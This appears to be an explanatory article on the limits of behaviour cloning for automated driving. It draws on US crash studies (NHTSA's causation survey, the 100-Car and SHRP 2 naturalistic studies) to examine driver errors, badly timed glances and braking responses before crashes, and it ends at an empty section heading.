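# What crash data show about the limits of driving learned by imitation

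## What do crash data record, and what does behaviour cloning learn?

Behaviour cloning builds an automated driver by copying a person or an expert program. Engineers record this demonstrator (called the "expert" in theory papers) driving, then train a neural network to output the action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. The trained network is a policy, a rule that maps what the vehicle observes to what it does. Behaviour cloning is a form of supervised learning, which is also used to train networks to label photographs from examples people have labelled. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) attributes the method's appeal to its simplicity and wide applicability, since nobody has to write down what good driving is.

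Road-safety researchers have spent decades studying what happens before cars crash, by coding police reports, sending investigators to crash scenes and putting cameras in volunteers' cars. Crashes arise in moments that typical driving seldom contains, usually after a driver makes an error. Behaviour cloning learns from recordings of typical driving, which raises the question of whether those recordings can teach a policy to handle the moments that lead to crashes. Answering it requires evidence from both crash research and behaviour cloning research, each of which has its own methods and limitations.

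### Three kinds of crash record

The broadest US crash statistics come from forms that police officers fill in after a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, samples these forms from an estimated six to seven million a year. According to NHTSA's *Crash Report Sampling System*, samplers draw reports from 60 areas chosen to reflect the country, and coders turn each report into about 120 data elements, using only the information in the report.

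That covers crashes across the country, from minor damage to deaths, but includes little about the last seconds before impact. The officer was not there and has to rely on people who were. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) lists reasons to treat drivers' accounts with caution: drivers often do not remember such fast events, some are injured or in shock, and some hide what happened out of embarrassment or fear of prosecution. Many crashes also never reach the police. Weighted answers from a telephone survey that NHTSA completed in 2010, in which respondents described 2,299 crashes, implied that about 30 per cent of crashes go unreported, mostly ones that damage only property.

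On-scene investigation gets closer to the causes of a crash. For NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), researchers tracked crashes as they happened and tried to arrive while the police and at least one of the vehicles were still there. They interviewed drivers, passengers and witnesses, inspected the vehicles and the road, and read event data recorders where they could. Of the 6,949 crashes they investigated between 2005 and 2007, 5,470 form a nationally representative sample.

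The researchers treated each crash as a simplified chain and recorded four things about it:

- the vehicle's movement just before the trouble began, such as going straight;
- the critical pre-crash event, which made the crash imminent, such as crossing the lane line;
- the critical reason, meaning the immediate reason for that event, such as a distraction inside the car;
- any associated factors that may have made a crash likelier.

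The critical reason is often the last failure in the chain of events before a crash. Investigators normally assign only one per crash, to a driver, a vehicle or the surroundings. NHTSA warns that the choice can be subjective, and that the critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. The survey left out minor crashes and those between midnight and 6 a.m. It included a crash only if an ambulance service had responded and one of the first three vehicles involved was a light passenger vehicle that had to be towed.

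NHTSA explains that technicians in its current programme, the Crash Investigation Sampling System, document physical evidence at the site after a crash enters the sample. They also gather information from vehicle damage, event data recorders and medical records (Brophy, 2025, *Updates on NHTSA's Crash Investigation Data Collection Activities*).

An investigator still has to reconstruct the seconds before impact. *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods* (2019) gives this as a reason for a third approach, the naturalistic driving study, in which cameras and sensors in volunteers' own cars record their everyday driving for months.

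The 100-Car study, by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, was the first large naturalistic driving study. Dingus and colleagues equipped 100 cars around Washington, DC, of which 78 belonged to the drivers and the rest were leased. Each car had five cameras, covering the driver's face and hands and the road on all sides. It also had radar units behind plastic number plates, and other sensors that logged acceleration, lane position, location and data from the car's own electronics. Drivers received no special instructions, and no experimenter rode with them. Over 12 to 13 months per car, 241 people drove about two million miles in almost 43,000 hours. To record more crashes, the team deliberately skewed the sample towards risk by choosing a region of heavy traffic and recruiting extra drivers under 25 and people with high mileage. The police learned of only 15 of the 82 crashes and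 minor collisions the study recorded.

The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) repeated the design on a much larger scale between 2010 and 2013. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) reports about 3,400 participating drivers at six sites across the United States. Their cars had four camera views, forward radar and accelerometers. *Crashing Left vs. Right* (Friedrich, Elias and Hunter, 2017) reports that participants were aged 16 to 98 and that recording lasted 12 to 24 months. The Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* reports a total of roughly 35 million miles and more than a million hours of video.

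A million hours of video is too much for people to watch, so Hankey and colleagues ran a dozen algorithms, called triggers, over 5.5 million trip files to flag moments for review. One trigger fired when the car braked at 0.65 g or harder (1 g is the acceleration of a falling object). Others fired on sideways acceleration of 0.75 g, on a sudden swerve, or when the anti-lock brakes activated. Analysts then checked the flagged moments on video and rejected most of them. Even for the most accurate trigger, the one for hard braking, only 22 per cent of flagged moments were real conflicts.

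Analysts sorted the remaining events into categories. In SHRP 2, a crash is any contact with an object, at any speed, that measurably transfers energy, or any unplanned departure from the road by at least one tyre. This covers everything from a clipped kerb to a rollover, so analysts also sort crashes into four levels of severity. An event is a near-crash if someone needed a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash and no crash happened. The 100-Car study used a stricter definition, which required a manoeuvre that approached the limits of what the vehicle could do, so near-crash counts from the two studies are not directly comparable.

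Analysts also coded randomly chosen stretches of ordinary driving, called baselines. The balanced SHRP 2 sample has 20,000 of them, divided among all participants according to how long each spent driving above 5 mph. Hankey and colleagues use mirror checks to explain why baselines are needed. Drivers check their mirrors constantly, including shortly before crashes, so a researcher with only crash data might conclude that checking mirrors is dangerous.

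The analysts filled in 75 variables for each crash or near-crash and 37 for each baseline. Many of the entries start five seconds before the precipitating event, such as the car in front braking. In periodic tests, the analysts matched an expert answer key on 88 per cent of items for crashes and near-crashes. Agreement was lower, between 70 and 80 per cent, on the driver's behaviour and the evasive manoeuvre, which matter most for working out what a driver did wrong and what a policy would have to do instead.

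The cameras are also in only one of the cars involved, so analysts usually know very little about what the other driver was doing. If another car nearly hits a participant's car from the side and the participant never brakes or swerves, the event may not set off any trigger. Hankey and colleagues expect that undetected events remain in the data, especially near-crashes. Naturalistic studies provide the best record of the seconds before a crash, but they cover volunteers and include few of the severe crashes that are common in police files.

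### From recording to policy

In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) used behaviour cloning to train a small network to imitate the built-in autopilot of CARLA, a driving simulator. Twenty times a second, the software recorded the car's sensor readings and the autopilot's throttle, brake and steering. This produced 448 recordings, most of them 30 seconds long, or about 3.3 hours of driving.

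Such a dataset is a long list of pairs, each made up of a situation and the action taken in it. Training needs a number that expresses how far the network's actions are from the demonstrator's, and this number is the loss. A common choice is the mean squared error, which *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions as one possible definition of the loss:

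$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded pairs, $s_i$ is the situation in the $i$-th pair, and $a_i$ is the action the demonstrator took there. The symbol $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network, and $\pi_\theta(s_i)$ is the action the policy outputs in situation $s_i$ given $\theta$. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences between the two actions, with one difference for each control. If the demonstrator steered at 0.10 and the policy outputs 0.12, with throttle and brake equal, the pair contributes 0.02 squared, or 0.0004. Training adjusts $\theta$ in many small steps, each of which tends to lower $L$.

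Other losses serve the same purpose. Kieto used squared error for steering and, for throttle and brake, a variant that grows more slowly when the difference is large. For policies that output probabilities, engineers reward the policy for giving the demonstrator's action a high probability. With all of these losses, the training signal still comes only from the recorded actions.

The formula has no term for collisions. It penalises a wrong action by its distance from the recorded one, whether the road was empty or a child was about to step out, and it gives every pair the same weight, $1/N$. Suppose Kieto's recordings had included one two-second emergency with the brake fully on. At 20 decisions a second, that is about 40 samples out of 236,882. A policy that never braked during the emergency might kill someone on a real road, but it would add less than 0.0001 to the average loss, which was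 about 0.0015 on held-out data.

Coverage is the extent to which the demonstrations contain the situations a policy will meet. To improve coverage, Kieto wrote a program that collected left turns, right turns and straight crossings in a controlled mix. Even so, 89 per cent of the training samples showed straight driving, because a car spends most of a 30-second recording approaching or leaving a junction. The car was braking in 2 per cent of the samples.

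### Low error and safe driving

Engineers usually first give a cloned policy an open-loop test on recordings kept out of training. The policy outputs an action for each recorded moment, and a program compares it with the demonstrator's action. Kieto held back the last 30 per cent of each recording for this test, and the policy's steering was off by 0.013 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. In closed-loop testing, the policy drives, and each action changes what the sensors register next.

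If a policy drives down a straight road at 30 mph for one minute and makes 20 decisions a second, its horizon, the number of decision steps in one run (written $T$ or $H$), is 1,200. Early in the drive, the policy could steer slightly wrong for a few steps, enough to leave the car pointing half a degree to the right.

In open-loop testing, this error doesn't affect the next frame, which was recorded from the demonstrator's car while it was still straight in its lane. A few small errors among 1,200 barely change the average. In closed loop, the car actually points half a degree to the right and drifts sideways by about 12 centimetres per second. If it starts 90 centimetres from the lane line, it reaches the line in under eight seconds unless the policy steers back. Whether the policy does so depends on what it learned, and if the demonstrator never let the car point that way, the recordings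 contain no example of the correction.

The example contains two ideas that recur throughout the literature on imitation. Covariate shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters in use. *Flow-ERD* (2026), a paper on traffic simulation, attributes it to a change in the model's input. In training, the model works from logged histories, but in use it works from histories that include its own earlier outputs. Compounding error occurs when a small mistake leads to unfamiliar situations, where further mistakes are more likely, so errors can grow over a drive. *LEAD* (2025), a study of policies that imitate a rule-based driver in simulation, still names compounding errors as a likely reason its policy drives worse than the driver it imitates.

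How much a mistake matters also depends on where it happens. Recoverability is how little harm one wrong action does if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Half a degree of drift is highly recoverable on an empty road but may not be beside an oncoming lorry.

A policy with a low open-loop error can also drive well. Kieto's policy drove for hours in closed loop, on familiar and unfamiliar routes, without a collision, but it was the only vehicle on the road. This is evidence that it could keep its lane and take its turns, but it doesn't show what the policy would do if another car pulled out in front of it. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, closed-loop success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that come up during the run, and even then coverage is not enough, because demonstrations can contain the demonstrator's own errors. Full coverage and error-free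 demonstrations are both hardest to get in what engineers call the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together account for a notable share of the risk.

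## Which errors and situations precede real crashes?

The National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey produced the first nationally representative US figures on what happens just before a crash. NHTSA drew the sample in four stages, choosing areas across the country, then a six-hour period of the day for each area, then days of the week, and finally a crash within the resulting block of time. Some crashes were more likely to be selected than others, so statisticians corrected for this by weighting each of the 5,470 crashes investigated. The weighted sample represents about 2,189,000 crashes. Weighting can change the results slightly. For example, cars that ran off the edge of the road make up 20 per cent of the investigated cases and 22 per cent of the weighted total.

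NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) reports that investigators assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94 per cent of crashes (±2.2 points at 95 per cent confidence). They assigned it to a vehicle fault in 2 per cent (±0.7) and to the surroundings in another 2 per cent (±1.3), about half of which involved slick roads. In the remaining 2 per cent, the critical reason is unknown.

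The table shows how NHTSA classifies drivers' errors. The percentages are shares of the crashes assigned to drivers, so recognition errors account for 41 per cent of those crashes and about 39 per cent of all crashes.

| Class of error | Share (95% margin) | Examples, with their shares |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41% (±2.2) | Failing to look, or looking without seeing (20.9%); distraction inside the car (10.6%); distraction outside it (3.7%); daydreaming and similar inattention (3.6%) |
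| Decision | 33% (±3.7) | Driving too fast for the conditions (8.4%) or for a curve (4.9%); wrongly assuming what someone else will do (4.5%); misjudging a gap or another vehicle's speed (3.2%) |
| Performance | 11% (±2.7) | Overcompensating (4.9%); poor directional control (4.7%); panicking or freezing (0.3%) |
| Non-performance | 7% (±1.0) | Falling asleep (3.1%); a heart attack or other physical impairment (2.4%) |
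| Other or unknown | 8% (±1.9) | |

The US National Academies describe performance errors as badly executed motor responses, such as overcorrecting after the car leaves its lane. That sequence resembles compounding error in a cloned policy. It leads to some crashes among human drivers, but far more often the driver has failed to notice something or has made a poor choice while still in full control of the car.

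### What the 94 per cent figure means

People often read the figure as the share of crashes that drivers cause. A resident who wrote to the Maine legislature about a bill read it this way, and contrasted the 94 per cent with the 2 per cent for mechanical failure to argue that no data show vehicle inspections make roads safer. The NHTSA summary filed with the letter contradicts that reading, since it includes the agency's usual warning that a critical reason is not a cause. It also explains that investigators looked at vehicles mainly from the outside. They could see a bad tyre but would have missed many internal faults, so the 2 per cent is weak evidence about inspections.

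The survey's method probably also inflates the share of crashes attributed to drivers. The single reason chosen for a crash is often the last failure in the causal chain, and a driver is usually the last person able to act. If a car slides off an icy bend where a tree hides the warning sign, an investigator can reasonably record "too fast for conditions". The crash then counts towards the 94 per cent attributed to drivers, and that figure doesn't reflect the ice or the tree.

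To look at the rest of the chain, Seacrist, Maheshwari and colleagues used video from the SHRP 2 naturalistic study. In *In-Depth Analysis of Crash Contributing Factors and Potential ADAS Interventions*, they applied the survey's categories to 369 crashes and listed every contributing factor before choosing the critical one. Driver error contributed to 97 per cent of the crashes, but that figure means little on its own because they had selected crashes in which the driver of the instrumented car had made an obvious error. Surroundings, including blocked views, poor signs, glare and complicated road layouts, contributed to 33 per cent of all the crashes and 44 per cent of the 64 most severe. Only 35 per cent of the crashes had a single contributing factor.

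Choosing the critical factor was also partly a matter of judgement. Two coders working independently picked the same one in 73 per cent of crashes. When they differed, the factor one had picked was usually on the other's list of contributing factors, so they mostly disagreed about emphasis. The wider team settled these differences in weekly reviews.

Seacrist and colleagues warn against concluding that automated driving would prevent nearly all crashes. The crashes with additional factors tended to happen at merges, in construction zones and in tunnels, which may be hard for automated systems too. The 94 per cent figure does support the narrower claim that in most crashes, a driver who had looked properly or chosen differently could have prevented the crash.

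The National Academies' *What Causes Roadway Crashes?* (2024) explains how the links combine using the "crash trifecta": an unsafe manoeuvre such as speeding or tailgating, a moment of inattention, and an unexpected event such as a deer running into the road. A driver can speed every day and look away many times an hour without encountering an unexpected event. This is a problem for behaviour cloning because recordings of ordinary driving could contain each element many times but rarely all three together.

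### Distraction, impairment and error on video

*Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, Guo and Hankey, 2016) compares 905 crashes with samples of ordinary driving, both from the SHRP 2 study, to find out how dangerous each error is. According to the AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes*, the crashes range from severe to minor and leave out 628 low-risk tyre strikes, such as a clipped kerb. Almost 90 per cent of the 905 crashes involved driver error, impairment, fatigue or distraction.

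For each behaviour, Dingus and colleagues calculated an odds ratio:

$$OR = \frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

Here $a$ is the number of crashes in which the driver was engaged in the behaviour, and $b$ is the number of comparison crashes in which the driver was not. The numbers $c$ and $d$ are the same counts for the baselines. A ratio of 1 means that the behaviour is as common before crashes as at other times. A ratio of 2 means, roughly, that the behaviour goes with twice the risk.

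Distraction as a whole had a ratio of about 2. *Distractions and emotions* (Hankey, 2016) reports that drivers faced this doubled risk for more than half of their trips. In a table that NHTSA reproduces from the study, dialling a handheld phone has a ratio of 12.2, with a wide confidence interval (5.6 to 26.4) because drivers were dialling in only 0.1 per cent of baselines. Texting had a lower ratio, 6.1, but appeared in 1.9 per cent of baselines, so it probably contributes to many more crashes than dialling does. Reaching for an object other than a phone had a ratio of 9.1, and adjusting the radio had a ratio of 1.9.

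Impairment was rarer than distraction but more dangerous. NEJM Journal Watch reports that drivers were visibly affected by alcohol, drugs, drowsiness or strong emotion in 1.92 per cent of baselines, with a risk 5.2 times as high. For errors of judgement, such as speeding, the risk was 11.1 times as high. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* reports that the risk was about 13 times as high when drivers travelled well above the speed limit, and nearly ten times as high when they were visibly angry, sad or agitated. Drivers who were interacting with a child in the back seat, by contrast, had a lower risk than the comparison group.

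These ratios depend heavily on the comparison group, which Dingus and colleagues called "model driving". Virginia Tech describes it as driving by people whom analysts had verified to be alert, attentive and sober. In the slides *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results*, Dingus acknowledges that this baseline produces higher odds ratios, as one would expect from a comparison with unusually good driving.

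*Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving* (Young, 2017) makes a more damaging criticism, using talking on a handheld phone as the test case. Part of the apparent danger of talking may come from other things the drivers were doing at the same time. Young reconstructed the counts as 34 crashes and 626 baselines with talking, against 235 crashes and 9,420 baselines in the comparison group. Dividing 34/235 by 626/9,420 gives the published ratio of 2.2. But 18 of the 34 talking drivers were also doing something else, such as browsing or reaching, while nobody in the comparison group was doing anything besides driving. Removing those 18 drivers, along with the 92 baselines that also mixed talking with another task, lowers the ratio to 1.2. Keeping all the talkers and comparing them with everyone who was not talking gives 1.3.

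Young also found that the comparison group was poorly named "model driving", because analysts had coded at least one driving error in 60 per cent of its crashes and 8 per cent of its baselines. The most common error in the baselines was exceeding the speed limit. In *Removing Biases from Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Secondary Tasks* (2017), Young removed the effect of these errors too. The odds ratio for talking then fell to 0.92, and most of the other activities looked protective. Young concludes that the danger comes from doing several activities at once or from combining one activity with a driving error.

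That last correction may go too far. If texting causes a crash by making the driver wander out of the lane, removing crashes with driving errors removes part of the effect that the study set out to measure. Young replies that driving errors tend to begin before short secondary tasks do. The confidence interval around 0.92 is also very wide, from 0.29 to 2.2. The data fit a harmless phone call better than one that doubles the risk, but they cannot rule out a doubling. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Large naturalistic study provides new window on driver distraction* reports that talking did raise the odds of a crash once researchers left out tyre strikes. The researchers again made the comparison with drivers who were only driving, and they did not adjust for the type of driver or the surroundings.

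Young's counts also allow a simpler comparison that avoids the disputed baseline. Among drivers not on a handheld call, 70 per cent of those about to crash were doing some secondary activity, compared with 50 per cent of those in ordinary driving. If engineers trained a policy on everything that drivers like the SHRP 2 volunteers did, about half of the examples would come from someone partly busy with something else.

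### How errors vary with age and method

Recognition errors also made up a larger share of driver errors in the crashes that Seacrist and colleagues studied on video, at 56 per cent, than in the causation survey, at 41 per cent. On-scene investigators blamed about half of recognition errors on failing to look properly and a quarter on distraction inside the car. On video, internal distraction was the most common, at 43 per cent, followed by failing to look properly, at 34 per cent. One possible reason is that drivers find it easier to tell an investigator that they didn't see the other car than that they were reading a message. Seacrist and colleagues also point to the growth in phone use between the two studies. A phone was involved in 31 per cent of the crashes in which internal distraction was the critical factor.

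Investigators may also undercount drowsiness. The causation survey listed falling asleep as the critical reason in 3.1 per cent of driver-assigned crashes. Dingus reports that about 10 per cent of crashes in SHRP 2 followed a period in which the driver's eyes were at least 80 per cent closed for more than 12 per cent of the time. Drivers met the same threshold in about 6 per cent of baselines. The two studies measure different things, and a drowsy driver may crash for some other reason, so the gap between 3.1 and 10 per cent is at most weak evidence of undercounting.

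Seacrist and colleagues compared drivers aged 16 to 19, 20 to 24, 35 to 54, and 70 and over, and found that recognition errors were the most common type in every group. Teenagers and young adults made more decision errors than the oldest drivers, who made more performance errors, including pressing the accelerator when they meant to brake. Relative to decision errors, performance errors were 11 times as likely among drivers 70 and over as among teenagers, with an interval from 3.5 to 34.7. Men and women did not differ in the types of error they made. The age of the demonstrators could therefore affect which mistakes end up in a set of recordings, though inattention would appear whoever was driving.

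### The situations in which drivers crash

Some drivers crash because they fall asleep or use a phone. These causes don't apply to a neural network, so the mix of human errors is a poor predictor of its mistakes. The physical situations that precede crashes are a better guide to what it will have to handle, because an automated car encounters the same junctions, bends and queues.

Most crashes in the causation survey began during routine driving. NHTSA reports that, just before the event that made the crash imminent, 46 per cent of the vehicles assigned the critical reason were going straight, 21 per cent were rounding a curve and 16 per cent were stopped in a traffic lane. That event was most often a vehicle turning or crossing at an intersection, so many of the stopped vehicles were probably waiting to pull out.

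The table compares those critical events with the crash types in Seacrist and colleagues' sample. The categories match only roughly. The survey has no rear-end category, so the rear-end row combines the cases in which the other vehicle had stopped (12.2 per cent) or was travelling in the same direction (4.8 per cent).

| Situation | Causation survey, 2005–2007 | SHRP 2 at-fault crashes (369) | Most severe of these (64) |
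|---|---|---|---|
| Turning or crossing at an intersection | 36% | 9% | 22% |
| Leaving the road | 22% | 55% | 28% |
| Rear-end | 17% | 26% | 44% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | No separate category | 1% | 6% |
| Other | 25% | 10% | 0% |

Crossing the lane line accounts for 11 points of the survey's "other" row, and travelling too fast for 5.

The columns differ largely because the studies counted different crashes. A car that slides into a ditch and drives out counts in SHRP 2, but the survey required an ambulance call and a towed vehicle. Among only the most severe SHRP 2 crashes, the share of road departures falls by half and the share of intersection crashes more than doubles. Seacrist and colleagues also left out crashes in which another road user was at fault, as well as drivers aged 25 to 34 and 55 to 69. An engineer's choice to count all crashes or only serious ones would therefore change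 which situations seem most important for a policy to learn.

Neither study has much data on pedestrians or cyclists. The SHRP 2 sample included only four crashes involving them, but all four were among the most severe. The survey's towing rule probably excluded many more, since a car that hits a pedestrian can often still be driven.

The errors that precede a crash vary with the situation. Seacrist and colleagues found that rear-end crashes came mainly from recognition errors, in which the driver was distracted or had not looked properly. Road departures had more varied causes: 44 per cent were due to recognition errors, 25 per cent to decision errors and 20 per cent to performance errors. A policy that reliably detected stopped cars and braked for them would avoid many of the rear-end crashes. Staying on the road also takes a suitable speed before a bend and sometimes a measured correction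 after a wheel has left the tarmac. Demonstrations by careful drivers contain many examples of suitable speeds but hardly any of these corrections.

### How far the old figures still hold

The share of crashes that involve human factors has stayed steady across studies. The National Academies cite a 1979 analysis of over 2,000 US crashes that found human factors played some part in nearly 93 per cent, and a 2023 analysis by Dong and Wood that included crashes from 2017 to 2020 and put the figure above 95 per cent. The similarity is less impressive because Dong and Wood drew on the earlier studies' classification schemes, and because "involved a human factor" is a looser test than "was assigned the critical reason". Both figures support the uncontroversial claim that drivers' behaviour matters in nearly all crashes.

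The finer breakdowns are probably more outdated. Phones have spread, and Seacrist and colleagues expect the share of recognition errors to keep rising as more cars come with built-in screens. Cars have also changed since NHTSA described the survey in 2008, when electronic stability control and lane-departure warnings were only starting to appear in new vehicles. Stability control helps prevent skids that take cars off the road. Automatic emergency braking, which US manufacturers agreed to fit as standard by 2022–2023, acts mainly on rear-end crashes. Seacrist and colleagues judged that it could have intervened in 48 per cent of the crashes they studied and 64 per cent of the most severe. They call these figures targets, because earlier simulations had shown current systems failing in some bad weather and at high speeds.

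If these systems work even moderately well, road departures and rear-end crashes should now make up a smaller share of US crashes than they did in 2005–2007, and intersection crashes a larger share. The survey's 36 per cent for intersections may therefore be too low for today's US traffic. The old shares are an even weaker guide outside the United States, because all of these studies covered American roads and mostly people in cars. The common crash situations are likely to be different in a city full of motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians.

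## What do drivers do in the last seconds before a crash?

The SHRP 2 video showed that rear-end crashes come mainly from drivers who are distracted or have not looked properly. But inattention alone can't explain these crashes, because drivers are distracted much of the time and rarely hit anything. In *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data*, Victor, Dozza and colleagues (2015) compared the timing of drivers' glances with the movement of the vehicle in front to find out why inattention only sometimes leads to a crash.

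### Badly timed glances

The sample consisted of 46 crashes and 211 near-crashes in which the instrumented car hit, or nearly hit, the vehicle ahead. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016), which reanalysed the same events, reports that these were all the rear-end cases in the SHRP 2 database in spring 2014, when it was still incomplete. For comparison, the team used matched baselines (ordinary driving by the same drivers in similar conditions) and random baselines, which were not matched in this way.

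Analysts used the face video to mark whether the driver was looking along the car's path at each moment of the last 12 seconds. Looking anywhere else, even at a mirror, counted as looking away. They also measured the width of the lead vehicle's image in the forward video, and its growth gives an estimate of the time to collision. This is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a 20-metre gap closing at 4 metres per second gives five seconds.

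Drivers looked away at least once during the last 12 seconds in 91 per cent of the crashes and 88 per cent of the matched baselines, so whether a driver looked away at all is a poor predictor of a crash. Timing made a much larger difference. Victor and colleagues found that, compared with drivers who looked ahead throughout the two seconds around when the lead vehicle's brake lights came on, those who looked away throughout had 9.3 times the odds of a crash and 3.7 times the odds of a near-crash. Because there were so few crashes, the size of the gap between those two ratios is uncertain.

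Victor and colleagues found that the best two-second window of glances for predicting a crash or near-crash ran from three seconds to one second before impact (or before the closest approach, in a near-crash). Adding glances from any earlier window didn't improve the prediction. A model that also included the length of the glances and an estimate of the driver's uncertainty about the road did somewhat better.

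Drivers who crashed had typically looked away just before the gap to the lead vehicle started to close, and they did not look back until a collision was unavoidable. Victor and colleagues call this a "perfect mismatch" between the length of the glance and how fast the situation changed. Many of these drivers probably had reason to think the glance was safe. In one common scenario, the lead vehicle blocked the driver's view of a queue building up quickly ahead.

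An example with invented numbers shows how the length of the glance and the rate of closing combine. Two cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), and the second is 1.2 seconds, or 24 metres, behind the first. The lead car brakes to a stop at 6 m/s², and the following car can brake equally hard. Both cars then need the same distance to stop, so the second car avoids a crash only if it starts braking within 1.2 seconds of the first:

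$$g + r \le h$$

Here $g$ is the part of the glance that remains after the lead car starts braking, $r$ is the time the driver takes to brake after looking back, and $h$ is the headway, the time gap between the cars. With $r$ at 0.4 seconds, the driver will crash if the glance lasts more than 0.8 seconds after the lead car starts braking. If the lead car brakes at only 2 m/s², the same driver can look away for up to 3.6 seconds without crashing.

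In the SHRP 2 events, drivers who looked away almost never crashed if their headway was more than two seconds when the glance began. But drivers often followed more closely than that, and they did not seem to leave much more room before looking away.

Most of the crashes in the sample involved glances of less than two seconds. A long glance is more dangerous than a short one, but drivers make far more short ones, so ordinary glances while the gap ahead is closing fast account for more crashes. *Methodological challenges of scenario generation validation* (Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues, 2023) studied the effect of long glances by simulation. The study took 103 German rear-end crashes, removed the following driver's evasive action, and replayed each crash with glances from ordinary SHRP 2 driving. Deleting the glances longer than two or three seconds substantially reduced the number of simulated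 crashes. Preventing long glances would avoid many crashes, but others would still happen after a glance that most drivers would consider harmless.

Victor and colleagues sorted the crashes into categories by how the driver's glance combined with the closing of the gap. In the category they call "inopportune glance", the driver looked away before the gap began to close. In another, the driver looked away when the gap was already closing, often in poor visibility, which probably made the approach harder to notice. One crash that fitted none of their categories followed a short glance that would probably have been safe with a normal stopping distance.

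Some drivers crashed while looking ahead. Four (9 per cent) watched the road for the full 12 seconds, and others looked away only at the start. Victor and colleagues did not study these crashes systematically, but they suggest false expectations, short headways and poorly executed manoeuvres as possible reasons. Markkula and colleagues offer anecdotal evidence for false expectations. When an attentive driver braked very late, the video often showed the vehicle ahead doing something unusual, such as signalling to leave the motorway and then stopping in its lane.

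*The perfect mismatch* (Eiríksdóttir, Engström and Bärgman, 2017) largely confirmed the mismatch in a second set of recordings, from monitoring devices in commercial vehicles. Engström and Bärgman also worked on the original study, so the confirmation is not fully independent. A master's thesis from Chalmers University, *Quantitative analysis of rear-end crash causation mechanisms based on naturalistic crash data*, repeated the analysis on 70 crashes and 30 near-crashes and found that drivers frequently ignored brake lights. Drivers who crashed were twice as likely as those who nearly crashed to have looked away after seeing the lead vehicle's brake lights come on for the last time.

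All of this evidence concerns rear-end events, and most of the SHRP 2 crashes among them were mild. Victor and colleagues expect that more severe crashes would include more of the rare cases in which a driver takes a long glance away from the road while the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing very fast.

Each part of the mismatch is common in everyday driving. Bärgman and colleagues used 1,791 half-minute stretches of ordinary SHRP 2 driving, which contained 4,604 glances away from the road, or about five a minute. Drivers had their eyes off the road for roughly 20 per cent of the time. Short headways are also common, and lead vehicles brake on almost every trip. A crash requires a glance to begin at about the moment a vehicle close in front starts to brake sharply. Drivers make this coincidence even rarer by looking away mainly when they expect nothing to happen. A large set of recordings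 could therefore contain thousands of glances and thousands of braking vehicles but no dangerous combination of the two.

### How drivers respond once they look back

In video of rear-end events, nearly all drivers brake or steer. Markkula and colleagues combined SHRP 2 events with 100 recordings from commercial fleets, mostly of lorries and buses. In the 323 events they could use, 309 drivers braked, some of whom also steered, and four only steered. The remaining ten did nothing, and all ten crashed. These results contradict the impression from police files that many drivers do nothing before a crash. *Steering or braking avoidance response in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and near-crashes* (Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of national crash data in which 68 per cent of crashes involved no evasive action.

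These figures slightly understate how often drivers fail to respond. Markkula and colleagues left out 11 events in which the driver was still looking away at the moment of impact or closest approach, and 13 in which the driver's eyes had last been closed, possibly from drowsiness. Every near-crash also includes a response by definition. Among the crashes alone, about 90 per cent of drivers responded.

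Most drivers who crash therefore do brake, but too late. Markkula and colleagues found that when drivers braked depended on how quickly the lead vehicle was growing in their view. A useful threshold was a time to collision of about five seconds. In 142 events, the driver was looking away when the time to collision fell below this threshold. These drivers started braking an average of 0.42 seconds after they looked back, and all but one started within a second. They tended to respond faster when the situation was more urgent at the moment they looked back.

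In the SHRP 2 crashes, many drivers looked back at the road only about 1.5 seconds before impact. Subtracting the 0.42 seconds leaves about one second for braking, a rough estimate because the two averages come from overlapping but different sets of events. Brake pressure takes part of that second to build, and Bärgman and colleagues note that drivers about to crash often brake less hard than the car and the road would allow.

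Drivers who were looking ahead responded less predictably. Of 122 such drivers, 20 began braking before the five-second threshold, 80 within a second after it, and 22 later. Brake lights explain little of this variation. In 59 per cent of the events in which Markkula and colleagues could time the braking, the lead vehicle's brake lights were on throughout the driver's last look at the road, and in 7 per cent they never came on. Markkula and colleagues suggest that drivers gradually accumulate evidence that they need to brake, mainly from the growing image of the vehicle ahead. Evidence that they don't need to brake, such as a turn signal, can delay the response.

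Few drivers steer to avoid a rear-end crash. Sarkar and colleagues analysed 286 SHRP 2 events with usable radar data, 278 near-crashes and 8 crashes. In 255 events the driver only braked, and in 31 the driver also steered into another lane. A clear escape path existed in 180 events, so most drivers who could have changed lanes did not. Nearly all of these drivers avoided a crash, so the data mainly show that braking was usually enough and give little evidence of what would have worked in the crashes.

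Sarkar and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict whether a driver would steer as well as brake. It reached 96 per cent accuracy with inputs that included the time to collision, the escape path and the driver's last glance. Drivers whose last glance had lasted more than 1.3 seconds were more likely only to brake. The accuracy is probably inflated because the researchers copied the few steering events many times to balance the data. The published scores imply a test set of 145 events, at least 70 of them steering events, but the original data contained only 31 steering events, so copies of the same event probably appeared in both training and testing. The classifier is therefore weak evidence that a long glance leaves no time to plan a lane change, though that explanation is plausible.

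### What a cloned policy would learn from these seconds

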